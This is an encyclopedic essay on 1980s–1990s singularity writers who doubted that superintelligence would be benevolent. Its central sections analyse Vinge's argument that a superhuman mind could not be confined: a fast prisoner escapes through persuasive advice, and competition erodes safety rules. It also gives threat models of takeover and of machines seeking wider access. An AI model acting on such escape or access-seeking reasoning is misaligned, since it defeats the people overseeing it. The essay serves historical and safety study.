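# Singularity writers before 2000 who did not assume superintelligence would be benevolent

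## Which singularity writers before 2000 doubted that superintelligence would be benevolent?

In the 1980s and 1990s a few scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers tried to work out what would follow if machines became more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec, Hugo de Garis, Robin Hanson and the young Nick Bostrom did not assume that great intelligence brings goodness with it. Some others did, and so expected such machines to be good. The five had little else in common. Vinge was uneasy about the future he forecast, Moravec was content with it, and de Garis expected people to fight a war over it.

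### Superintelligence and the Singularity

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition closely follows Bostrom's *FAQ* post (1998) to the Extropians list, an email list for people interested in the far future of technology. Bostrom left open what the mind would run on (a digital computer, a network of them, a human brain with extra circuitry) and whether it would be conscious.

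Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify what a superintelligence would want. He evidently did not take "wisdom" to imply benevolence, though in ordinary speech the word suggests good judgement about how to live. Later in the same post, he wrote that "the big question" was what people can do to make superintelligence more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He would have had no reason to ask this if his definition had settled it.

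In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into being and earlier models of the future stop working. He saw four ways of getting there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a comparable break from minds that ran such simulations much faster still, because they would also create more intelligent minds in even less time. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

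Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, while he himself saw the superhuman mind as the essence of the singularity. One can believe in superintelligence without believing in a sudden break. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reported that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, disagreed about whether any abrupt change was coming.

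Vinge defined the Singularity as a point beyond which earlier models of the future can't be relied on. That would include optimistic models, such as any that assume more intelligent beings are kinder.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The statistician I. J. Good published the reasoning behind Vinge's runaway earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the philosopher David Chalmers still treats it as the basic argument in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine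 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Before the proviso, Good's argument concerns only what the machine can do. He dealt with what it will choose to do by adding a condition, that the machine tell people how to control it. The condition is odd because it makes people depend on the machine's goodwill when they have no other way to control it.

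Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But years before, in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", which implies that they would not acquire this aim just by being intelligent.

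Later writers often left out the proviso. According to a book excerpt on Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always omit it, and Bostrom ended the quotation just before it in his 2005 history. Vinge quoted the passage in full but complained that Good had not pursued the thought to its "most disturbing consequences", since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) doubted that such a machine would be docile, calling it rather naive to think that people could build one that obeyed human commands. He would not apply his word for such machines, "artilect" (from "artificial intellect"), to any that did.

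### What it means not to expect benevolence

The expectation of benevolence is the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind will be good, or good to humans, because it is intelligent. An engineer who expects a machine to behave well because its builders gave it decent aims does not hold this belief, and neither does someone who expects peace because nobody will be short of anything. Being good is also different from being good to humans, since a mind might be good by some high standard and still do nothing for them.

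A surviving issue of the list's digest, Extropians Digest (1993), contains an exchange about whether greater intelligence leads to peace. Moravec had been sharing draft chapters about a robot-filled future that he suggested would be fairly peaceful on Earth. Hanson asked whether war comes from stupidity and would therefore disappear as minds improved. He would have liked to think so, but found it "not at all obvious". Moravec immediately replied that he had only meant sometimes, and gave the example of the nuclear standoff, in which both sides understood the consequences of an all-out exchange and avoided one. That restraint was prudence, since each side feared retaliation, and a superintelligence facing humans might have no such fear. Moravec also thought prosperity would remove most of the instinctive triggers of aggression, but that would be an effect of circumstances rather than intelligence.

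De Garis argued in 1990 that nobody could know how a superintelligence would behave. Artilects would experiment on their own structure in ways humans could not follow, so humans "could never be sure" that the machines' attitudes would stay favourable. On this view, things might still turn out well, but nobody has grounds for counting on it.

Believing that harm is likely is a stronger position, and fewer of these writers took it than their reputations suggest. Vinge came close. He wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. But he did not say how likely these outcomes were.

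Moravec's attitude was different because it was a value judgement rather than a forecast. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he wrote that humanity will, depending on one's point of view, have produced "a worthy successor". He told the list in the same July that in "the easiest future" the robots take over as soon as they can. Someone who sees the machines as heirs can accept every gloomy prediction about biological humans without minding much. So a writer could doubt that superintelligence would be good to humans without fearing it or wanting anyone to stop building it.

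### The writers

Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University, argued in his 1993 essay that people could not keep a superhuman mind safely confined. He prepared the essay, his main text on the subject, for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored that March.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described robots succeeding humans in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). *The Age of Robots* gives a shorter account and forecasts four generations of robots, with brainpower rising from that of a reptile to that of a human by about 2040.

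De Garis worked on artificial neural networks and by the end of the 1990s headed the Brain Builder Group at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, De Garis (1989) predicted that world politics would come to center on which species should dominate the planet, and called for a world conference on the question. In the 1990 paper, which he wrote in May 1989, he named the two sides of the conflict he expected: "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", who would oppose this.

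Hanson, now known as an economist at George Mason University, was contributing to the Extropians list in 1993. He had come to think that futurists were careless about economics, and he wanted to study the subject. He figures in this history mainly for his posts to the list and for a two-week debate there on Vinge's singularity in September 1998, from which he published a selection.

Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he posted his definition of superintelligence in August 1998. Earlier that year he and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association. In further posts in 1999 he wrote about an agent's "fundamental values", the things it wants for their own sake.

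By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another regular on the list, wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He planned to start with what Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described as a "seed AI", a modest program able to rewrite its own code to make itself smarter and smarter. Yudkowsky also believed that if there is a moral truth, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it. He has since changed his mind, and in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) he is the one debater who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

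| Date | Writer | Text | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | *Mind Children* | Book |
| June 1989 | de Garis | *What If AI Succeeds?* | *AI Magazine* |
| 1990 | de Garis | *The 21st. Century Artilect* | *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* |
| March 1993 | Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | VISION-21 symposium |
| June 1993 | Moravec | *The Age of Robots* | Conference proceedings, April 1994 |
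| July 1993 | Hanson and Moravec | Exchange on *The Age of Robots* | Extropians list |
| August 1998 | Bostrom | *FAQ* entry on superintelligence | Extropians list |
| September 1998 | Hanson and others | Debate on Vinge's singularity | Extropians list |
| 1999 | Bostrom | Posts on fundamental values | Extropians list |
| 1999 | Moravec | *Robot* | Book |

### The Extropians list

The list grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue in 1988. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. By Goertzel's account, the email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The community was mostly libertarian and enthusiastic about every kind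 of technology. In 2005 Bostrom conceded that the quality of posts on lists of this kind had varied ("putting it mildly"), but he thought the best were well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technologies.

Extropians did not agree about benevolence. Goertzel quotes More as promising that the self-transformed superior human "will exude benevolence" out of health and self-confidence. Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with Moravec's detachment about the end of the human race, and he called the contradiction both the movement's core weakness and a main source of its energy. He also wrote that Extropians regarded morals as biologically and culturally relative. If most of them did, they had little reason to expect a superintelligence to discover the right morals, though Yudkowsky's example is a reason not to assume that everyone on the list held the same view.

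Much of what they wrote in the first years is out of reach. Subscribers originally paid to join and were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. More (1996) told a subscriber that August that there was no archive of the first five years and that a web archive had begun a couple of weeks before. When Yudkowsky (1999) heard that nobody had archived the early days, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied that he had practically all of it himself, from 1991 or 1992 on, and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. His two statements are consistent if he meant in 1996 that there was no public archive. A little of this private material seems to have surfaced since. The digest with the exchange between Hanson and Moravec went to an account named "more" at the University of Southern California, where More took his doctorate, so it probably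 comes from his own mailbox.

The record is extensive from the summer of 1996 onward. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post about a tool for searching the archive, gives a total of about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages including the successor list. Because much less survives from earlier years, when an argument appears on the list in 1998 or 1999, we can safely conclude only that this is the earliest copy anyone can now read. Someone may well have made the same argument in 1992 to a few paying members who had agreed not to pass it on.

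## Why did Vernor Vinge think a superhuman intelligence could not be confined?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that confining a superhuman mind to make it safe was "intrinsically impractical", whether by limiting its physical access to the world or by building rules into it. He thought a fast enough mind would escape physical confinement. He thought rules might make a mind safe but would also make it weaker than minds without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He also didn't think governments could avoid the problem by banning superhuman machines.

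### What Drexler proposed

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and would threaten the human status quo, but argued that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". He cited Drexler's book without giving a page number.

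In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) was less confident about confinement than Vinge's summary suggests. He worried a great deal about assemblers, molecular machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He wanted the democracies, which he expected to lead the field, to keep early assemblers in sealed laboratories. He also proposed contests inside such laboratories, in which engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated engineering systems would invent threats and defences and test them against each other. This is close to the arrangement Vinge described, since the dangerous things stay inside and people take out the designs that work.

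Drexler thought of sealed laboratories as a way to buy time. He called hiding behind a wall "brittle", though he was talking about keeping hostile replicators out, not keeping a mind in. For lasting protection he proposed "active shields", automated defences somewhat like white blood cells, and he expected AI to help design them. He wrote that if the democracies could use engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers for one year, they could build shields based on a million years' worth of engineering. Vinge's confined intelligence also thinks a million times faster than its captors, so the two men were picturing machines of similar speed, though Drexler's were working for people.

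Drexler noted that institutions hold other institutions in check, and took this as a sign "that AI systems can control AI systems". He listed "Can we trust this AI system?" among future technical questions, and wanted public procedures modelled on the courts to settle such questions. Vinge mentions neither idea in his summary.

### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that physical barriers would fail. In it, you are locked in your own house and can exchange only a little data with your masters outside, who think perhaps a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that, given some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

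In *Technological Singularity*, published in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter, Vinge (1993) changed the wording so that the prisoner simply finds "a way to escape". The earlier wording makes the better argument because it shows where confinement is weak. People confine such a mind in order to use its answers, so the answers have to reach people who will act on them. There would be no reason to build a mind whose answers nobody reads, though it might be perfectly safe.

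Vinge called a mind that is human in quality but very fast "weakly superhuman". He thought qualitatively better minds would matter more in the end, but the weak kind suits the argument about confinement because readers can imagine being one. The argument also presumably extends to more intelligent minds, since a prison that cannot hold a fast human is unlikely to hold them.

A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailer gets about 2,740 years of thought in one outside day. Vinge thought it would need only "a period of years" to escape. Five years of thought would take 2.6 outside minutes, enough time for a jailer who reads 230 words a minute to read about 600 words. The table gives the same calculations for slower prisoners, assuming the jailer never stops reading.

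| Prisoner's speed compared with the jailer's | Thought in one outside day | Outside time for five years of thought | Words the jailer can read in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 days | 6 months | 60 million |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 44 hours | 600,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,740 years | 2.6 minutes | 600 |

Thinking faster gives the prisoner longer to consider each word, but it doesn't get more words out of the house. At the speed Vinge imagined, about a million times the jailer's, the prisoner has practically unlimited time to think, and the limit is how fast the jailer can read. Conversation is even slower, because the prisoner waits almost two years for a reply that takes the jailer one minute to type.

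How much this matters depends on what the prisoner can work out alone. It can do pure mathematics without outside information, but it can learn about its jailers' character, the layout of the place and the state of the world only as fast as its data access allows. Vinge himself doubted that speed was always enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and plainly thought it wouldn't. If speed can't make up for a lack of ability, it may not make up for a lack of information either.

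Still, a jailer has no reason to feel safe reading only 600 words. People make serious decisions after reading less, and the prisoner would have had five years to draft this page. A jailer who reads at the same rate for an eight-hour day gets through about 110,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel, and the prisoner has centuries to study each reply. So the limit on reading slows the prisoner down without making the jailers safe, and I guess Vinge would have been content with that conclusion.

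Vinge assumed that the jailers would leave the machine running. They could instead run it for one second, which would give it eleven and a half days to think about a single question, then take the answer and start again from a clean copy with no memory of the earlier run. Vinge himself gave a reason to do something like this. He expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks at this speed is more than 57,000 years for the machine. Later in the essay he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which the machine would reach in a day or two of outside time. Short runs would keep the machine from having the "period of years" on which the thought experiment depends, but the jailers could not get any answer that takes it more than eleven and a half days to find.

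Vinge's figure of a million was only an illustration, introduced with the word "say". A million is about twenty doublings. If machines first matched human thought at human speed, and hardware then doubled in speed every eighteen months to two years, they would take thirty to forty years to become a million times faster. Vinge expected much faster progress because the machines would be designing their successors. Even so, people might have some time to practise confining machines that think only ten or a thousand times as fast as they do.

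Drexler's book may contain the best reply, though he published it seven years before the essay it answers. In Vinge's argument, all the guards are human. If some were machines, they could think as fast as the prisoner and read everything it writes, which would remove its advantage in speed. Drexler observed that successful defences in nature and society usually set similar systems against each other, such as immune cells against germs or police against criminals, and that the defender has the advantage of home ground. But the machine guards would also be superhuman, so somebody would have to know that they can be trusted, since a guard that shares the prisoner's aims is worse than no guard.

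People confining a superintelligence can also test its answers without trusting it. Drexler wanted to test shields in sealed laboratories and then in Earthlike environments in space before anyone relied on them, and a mathematical proof can be checked line by line. Testing works well for designs and theorems but badly for advice on politics or strategy, where the only real test is to follow the advice. Even with designs, a test catches only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

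Together, these replies suggest that "intrinsically impractical" is too strong. People who asked the machine narrow questions, allowed it only short runs and checked every answer might confine it for a long time, but they would get very little out of it. If they read every word before acting, a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do could deliver results only as fast as they could read. They would have good reason to check less and allow the machine to do more, especially if they thought someone else was already doing so.

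### Rules that make a weaker machine

Vinge's objection to built-in rules relies on competitive pressure. His example was Asimov's Laws, which forbid the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction from harming people and require them to obey. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device clearly less able than the "unfettered versions", and that human competition would therefore favour the dangerous ones. He did not claim that a superhuman mind would break such rules.

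The first step has some merit. A machine without rules can use every plan available to a machine of the same design with rules, as well as the plans those rules forbid, so it should do at least as well in a contest where only results count. But results are seldom all that counts when machines deal with people. Customers give more business to an agent they know will not cheat them, and a machine that reliably keeps its rules might likewise get work that nobody would give to one without rules.

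Whether competition favours dangerous machines also depends on whom they harm. If owners know that an unfettered machine is likely to turn on them, they have good reason to buy a safer one. Competition favours the unfettered machine when the harm falls on outsiders, comes late, or is hard to foresee. Vinge didn't say which of these he expected. A superhuman machine could plausibly meet all three conditions, since it might serve its owner very well until nobody could control it, but Vinge didn't make this argument, which his case needed.

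Vinge also compared machines built at the same time, but the first group to succeed might be a year ahead of everyone else. Rules might make its machine slower, yet it could still be far better than anything its rivals own. Drexler counted on a lead of this kind. He wanted the democracies far enough ahead to "proceed with caution", and warned that they might well panic if they felt they were losing the race. He also thought the leader would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. That is an ugly sort of safety, but it would interrupt the competition Vinge's argument relies on. Drexler weakened this hope a little by writing that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal, which suggests that a lead may be very valuable but very hard to judge.

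Vinge later made his argument depend more explicitly on how the transition happened. In comments written in 2003 and published with a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", where the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. The worst hard takeoff he could think of was an arms race between two states with rival secret projects, in which people surrender all control to very destructive goals in the last few hours. He thought a soft takeoff would leave much more room for planning and experiment. People could test rules on weaker machines, learn how much the rules reduced the machines' abilities, and perhaps agree to accept that loss together.

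### Does the prisoner have to want to leave?

Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves confined to the house, where they would naturally want to be free, but he did not argue that a machine would want this too. Apart from that assumption, his argument does not depend on the prisoner's character, because a prisoner who hates the jailers and a kind one who could be curing diseases outside would both want to leave.

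Someone who is certain that superintelligence will be benevolent can accept Vinge's argument and be glad that confinement will fail. But if the argument is right, the outcome depends on the machine's goals, and Vinge did not expect intelligence to guarantee good ones.

Vinge's argument assumes that the confined intelligence wants to be free, though, and people who study actual AI systems have challenged that assumption. The introduction to a talk by Drexler (2018), *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that early discussions of advanced AI had to extrapolate from human thinking because existing AI was so rudimentary. Vinge's prisoner is a clear example. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* explains why a machine might be different. Evolution selected animals for survival, whereas developers adjust an AI system's parameters to reduce its errors on training tasks such as predicting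 text or following instructions. The essay calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and has no survival drive by default. Such a system might have no interest in escaping, however long it was confined.

Vinge had already imagined a machine that does not want to leave, one whose makers have ensured that it does no harm. He called Asimov's dream "a wonderful one" and described a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to grant every safe wish ("whatever that means") with 99.9% of its time left over. The house argument does not apply to such a machine, since it isn't trying to get out. His only objection to it was that competition would favour other machines.

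The first argument can also hold for a machine that cares nothing about liberty or survival. If such a machine has a long and difficult task, it has a reason to want more access whenever that would make the task easier. People who assign ambitious tasks may therefore give it this motive without meaning to. Anthropic disclosed that in 2026 AI models acted in real outside systems during security tests, but misconfigured tests had connected them to the internet, so we can learn little from these incidents about whether a fast mind could get past a properly built barrier.

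Perhaps a machine could escape confinement without wanting to. If the people confining it profit from its advice, they will notice that the advice improves when the machine knows more and can do more. They may then widen its access step by step until it is no longer meaningfully confined. Vinge did not put it this way, but this would require only the competition he described elsewhere in the essay.

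### Why not forbid it?

Vinge also thought that people could not avoid the danger by agreeing not to build the machine. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He mentioned stories in which laws forbid "a machine in the form of the mind of man", a phrase from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and said that such laws or customs merely ensure that someone else gets the machines first.

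Vinge's sentence about "someone else" fits a ban in one country much better than a ban everywhere, since it is unclear who that would be if all the governments are afraid. Drexler disagreed with Vinge about confinement but agreed with him about bans, and had already argued the matter in far more detail. He argued that if some researchers hold back for reasons of conscience, others will carry on the work. A popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power, so its greatest success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler thought a worldwide treaty more promising, but saw two obstacles to it. First, ordinary computing leads to AI in small, profitable steps with no natural stopping point, whereas nuclear technology requires certain isotopes of rare metals and so can be defined and banned. Second, software is intangible, so nobody could be sure that some laboratory,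 or eventually "some hacker in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough.

Drexler did not think force was any more promising. One power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, then watch the whole world forever while resisting the temptation to build the machines itself. He still thought opposition could be useful, because well-chosen delays could postpone a danger until people were ready for it. Vinge's either-or leaves out the value of delay. Even a ban that failed after thirty years would give people that time to learn how to build a safer machine.

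Confinement and a ban would both be even harder to apply to the other routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described. His argument about confinement concerns a computer that is separate from people. But he thought that improving human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably much easier than creating pure AI, and that the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. He wrote that most of the developers involved did not even recognise what they were working on. There is no sensible way to confine a mind that partly consists of its users, and a law against it would have to forbid a long series of ordinary improvements to computers.

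Competition can also give states a reason to stop each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which a state that tries to win sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The "deadly fear" that Vinge thought useless has some effect here, because no state has to trust another's promise to abstain. Each side would still have to detect the other's project in time, which is the problem Drexler raised, and deterrence might only slow the race.

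The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, takes a position between these. He wants humanity to postpone building such machines, indefinitely if necessary, until their makers can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. He grants that the logic of arms races will be hard to resist, and that the historical record suggests we shouldn't count on such restraint. Vinge's argument seems to support little more than that. The advantages he listed make abstention unlikely, but he called the Singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

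Even that inevitability depended on the Singularity being possible at all. In the 2003 comments, Vinge said he now considered the strongest argument against it to be that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise software that used it well. He offered a half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so each tenfold improvement in hardware yields the same small gain in software. In April 2005, his *Talk for USENIX'05* described the Singularity as "a little extreme" and as the most likely non-disastrous future.

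## What did Vinge expect superhuman minds to do with humanity?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described several ways superhuman minds might treat people, without settling on one. The possibilities range from human extinction to a golden age of near-immortality, and include a kind of servitude that he thought might be more frightening than extinction. He hoped people could influence the outcome but was not sure how.

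### The comparison with animals

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or confine a superhuman mind, then asked how bad the era after the Singularity could be. He had no theory of what such minds would want, so he relied on an analogy with the different ways people relate to animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses would be implausible after the Singularity, but he didn't rule out the rest. He was still using the comparison in April 2005, when he listed it under "nightmare analogies".

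The comparison is good evidence against expecting superintelligence to be benevolent. People are far more intelligent than pigs and know that pigs can suffer, yet they raise and kill them for food. Something other than intelligence must account for the difference between a person who keeps a pig as a pet and an equally intelligent neighbour who eats one. So even though concern for animals has grown as people have learned more about them, the way people treat pigs can't be explained only by saying that people are not intelligent enough yet.

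The way people treat animals shows that a powerful mind which doesn't share the interests of weaker ones can hurt them badly, but it is much weaker evidence that superhuman minds will do harm. People also protect some animals and never think about most species. An animal's fate depends largely on whether people want something from it, whether it lives where they want to build, and whether they like it. The comparison leaves open what a superhuman mind would want. Machines don't eat meat, so they would lack one of the reasons people kill animals. Animals also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will design at least the first of these machines. Vinge recognized this last point, writing "We are the initiators". He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that a small push can set off, though he admitted that it might be hard to know which push was the right one.

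In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested a gentler comparison, with bacteria, which share the planet with humans without being under their control. Vinge found it plausible that humans and superhumans could live in the same area. He thought superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck in the places where people live.

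### Minds used as parts

Vinge thought extinction might be less scary than a future in which minds of roughly human ability run devices or work as self-aware parts of something larger. He expected a greatly superhuman mind to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind made up of many simpler agents, and he thought some of the agents would be very competent. Some of the human-level minds might only process signals, and Vinge thought these would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human apart from a one-sided "dedication" that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans still around.

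Vinge didn't explain why this would be worse than extinction. Presumably it is because such a mind would be aware of its life and unable to want a different one. In the April 2005 talk, Vinge thought it very likely that "plenty of unpleasant jobs" would remain for creatures of about human intelligence.

Vinge's scenario does not require malice. People don't think about the welfare of the brain cells they see with, and a larger mind might think as little about the welfare of its parts. The scenario's weak point is the assumption that those parts would be aware. A designer who wanted only signal processing would leave out self-awareness if it took extra resources and did nothing useful. The scenario therefore requires that awareness either comes with competence or is too much trouble to remove.

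### Good's rule for treating inferiors

Vinge found one reason for hope in a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He asked readers in 1993 to help him find the source, and still didn't have it when he annotated the essay ten years later. He called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

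Among equals, following the ordinary Golden Rule is often in your interest, because the people you treat well or badly can do the same to you. Weaker minds can't do this to a much stronger one, so any reward for treating them kindly has to come from above. A mind would treat its inferiors well in the hope that a still greater mind will notice and treat it well in turn. But if the greater mind does so only because it hopes for the same from a mind above itself, then the most powerful mind has no reason to follow the rule. The second most powerful mind can't expect kindness from the first, so it has no reason to follow the rule either, and the same reasoning applies to every mind below it.

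The rule might hold if no mind could be sure it was the most powerful. Vinge expected each generation of minds in the Singularity to create more intelligent ones, which would give them some reason for doubt. But a mind that could stop anyone from building its successor would have much less reason to worry about being surpassed.

Vinge didn't attempt this analysis. He said only that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in our universe. This returns to the comparison with animals, with humans as the superiors, and their record so far is not very encouraging.

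Vinge (2010) later suggested a more practical reason for machines to keep humans around, in his notes for an AI conference. He argued that disasters can happen to any kind of being and that machines may always have some disadvantages compared with biological life, so they should welcome ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup". But a backup wouldn't need to include billions of people, and none of them would need to live well.

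### Making people more intelligent

Vinge thought that if people could have whatever they asked for, they should ask to become their own successors, because memory of their origins would temper any injustice. In that case, those who chose to stay as they were would get "benign treatment", perhaps even the appearance of being in charge. He therefore took a special interest in intelligence amplification (IA), which means making people more intelligent through computers, networks and eventually direct links to the brain. For example, he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and advisory programs to take guidance from their users.

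Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a separate machine, but he admitted that he couldn't. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people see competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, and that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one descended from "fang and talon".

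In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited a version of this objection to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except Gannis's choice of himself.

The objection also weakens the animal comparison, which draws on the behaviour of a species that evolved to hunt. Evolution gave people the appetites behind that behaviour, along with pity and love of children, and a machine need not inherit any of them. A mind without malice may still not care what happens to anyone, so Vinge was right to write "might possibly".

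In the September 2005 talk he still favoured amplification, because it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. He didn't think anyone could ban secret military work on it. To reduce the danger, he wanted much more public research, with as many people as possible sharing the benefits. He said humanity as a whole was already a "greater-than-human source of wisdom".

### Why good and evil might not apply

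Amplified humans who kept improving would not stay recognisably human for long. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that is better in kind, not just faster. In his essay, a dog's mind run at high speed still lacks human insight, because extra time doesn't supply the mental equipment it is missing. He added that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, "we might see something different".

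Vinge thought most speculation pictured superintelligences as fast humans, and that people would guess better by thinking about strong superhumanity, meaning minds that differ from human minds in more than speed. His main guess was that such minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could then copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on separate, unchanging minds that exchange very little information.

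This is convincing for only part of morality. Promises, punishment and property all assume that persons last and can be told apart, and it's hard to say what they would mean among minds that merge and divide. Suffering depends much less on those assumptions. If one of the dedicated components in Vinge's bad scenario is miserable, a fast connection to the rest doesn't make that acceptable. Vinge was aware of some of this tension. He wrote that from one angle the vision was a place where "we can truly know one another", and from another it was a lot like his worst case. He also thought that some notions of ethics would still apply, and saw glimmerings of them in Good's rule.

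In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for a 1996 science fiction convention that he attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge argued against reasoning from humanity's treatment of animals. Bacteria pass genes to one another across species, so even the losers contribute to later solutions, and when a company fails, its people and knowledge usually go elsewhere. He thought competition among superhuman minds might be like this, and that their world "need not be a cruel world". These are also only analogies. A failed company's employees survive because they are separate from the company, but Vinge expected minds to stop being separate in this way.

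Vinge was agnostic about whether superhuman minds would destroy humanity. In 1998 he wrote that his idea of the Singularity unfortunately "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In September 2005 he saw many reasons to be hopeful if the transition took years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic if it took less than about a hundred hours. He leaned towards expecting the fast transition he feared. In 1998 he hoped for a slow one but thought it would be "superfast", and on the Extropians list that September he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome.

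### Can people understand posthumans at all?

All these guesses assume that people can say something useful about minds far beyond their own, which Vinge had often denied. In 1998 Hanson arranged a discussion of Vinge's ideas. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Drexler and Moravec were invited but were not among the thirteen.

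The most frequent criticism this time was of Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable, rather than the objection he was used to hearing, that machines would never equal people. He had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas a creature that can should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, though perhaps slowly. Hal Finney, another member of the list, pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly, for example, keeps away from people as possible threats, and is often right to do so.

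Bostrom's objection is the most relevant to benevolence. He argued that if people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they have no reason to try to make it go well, because they can't foresee what any action would do. Nor could they be confident about whether superintelligence will be kind or cruel.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by processes it wasn't conscious of. He now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also said that if the takeoff was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life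 and death".

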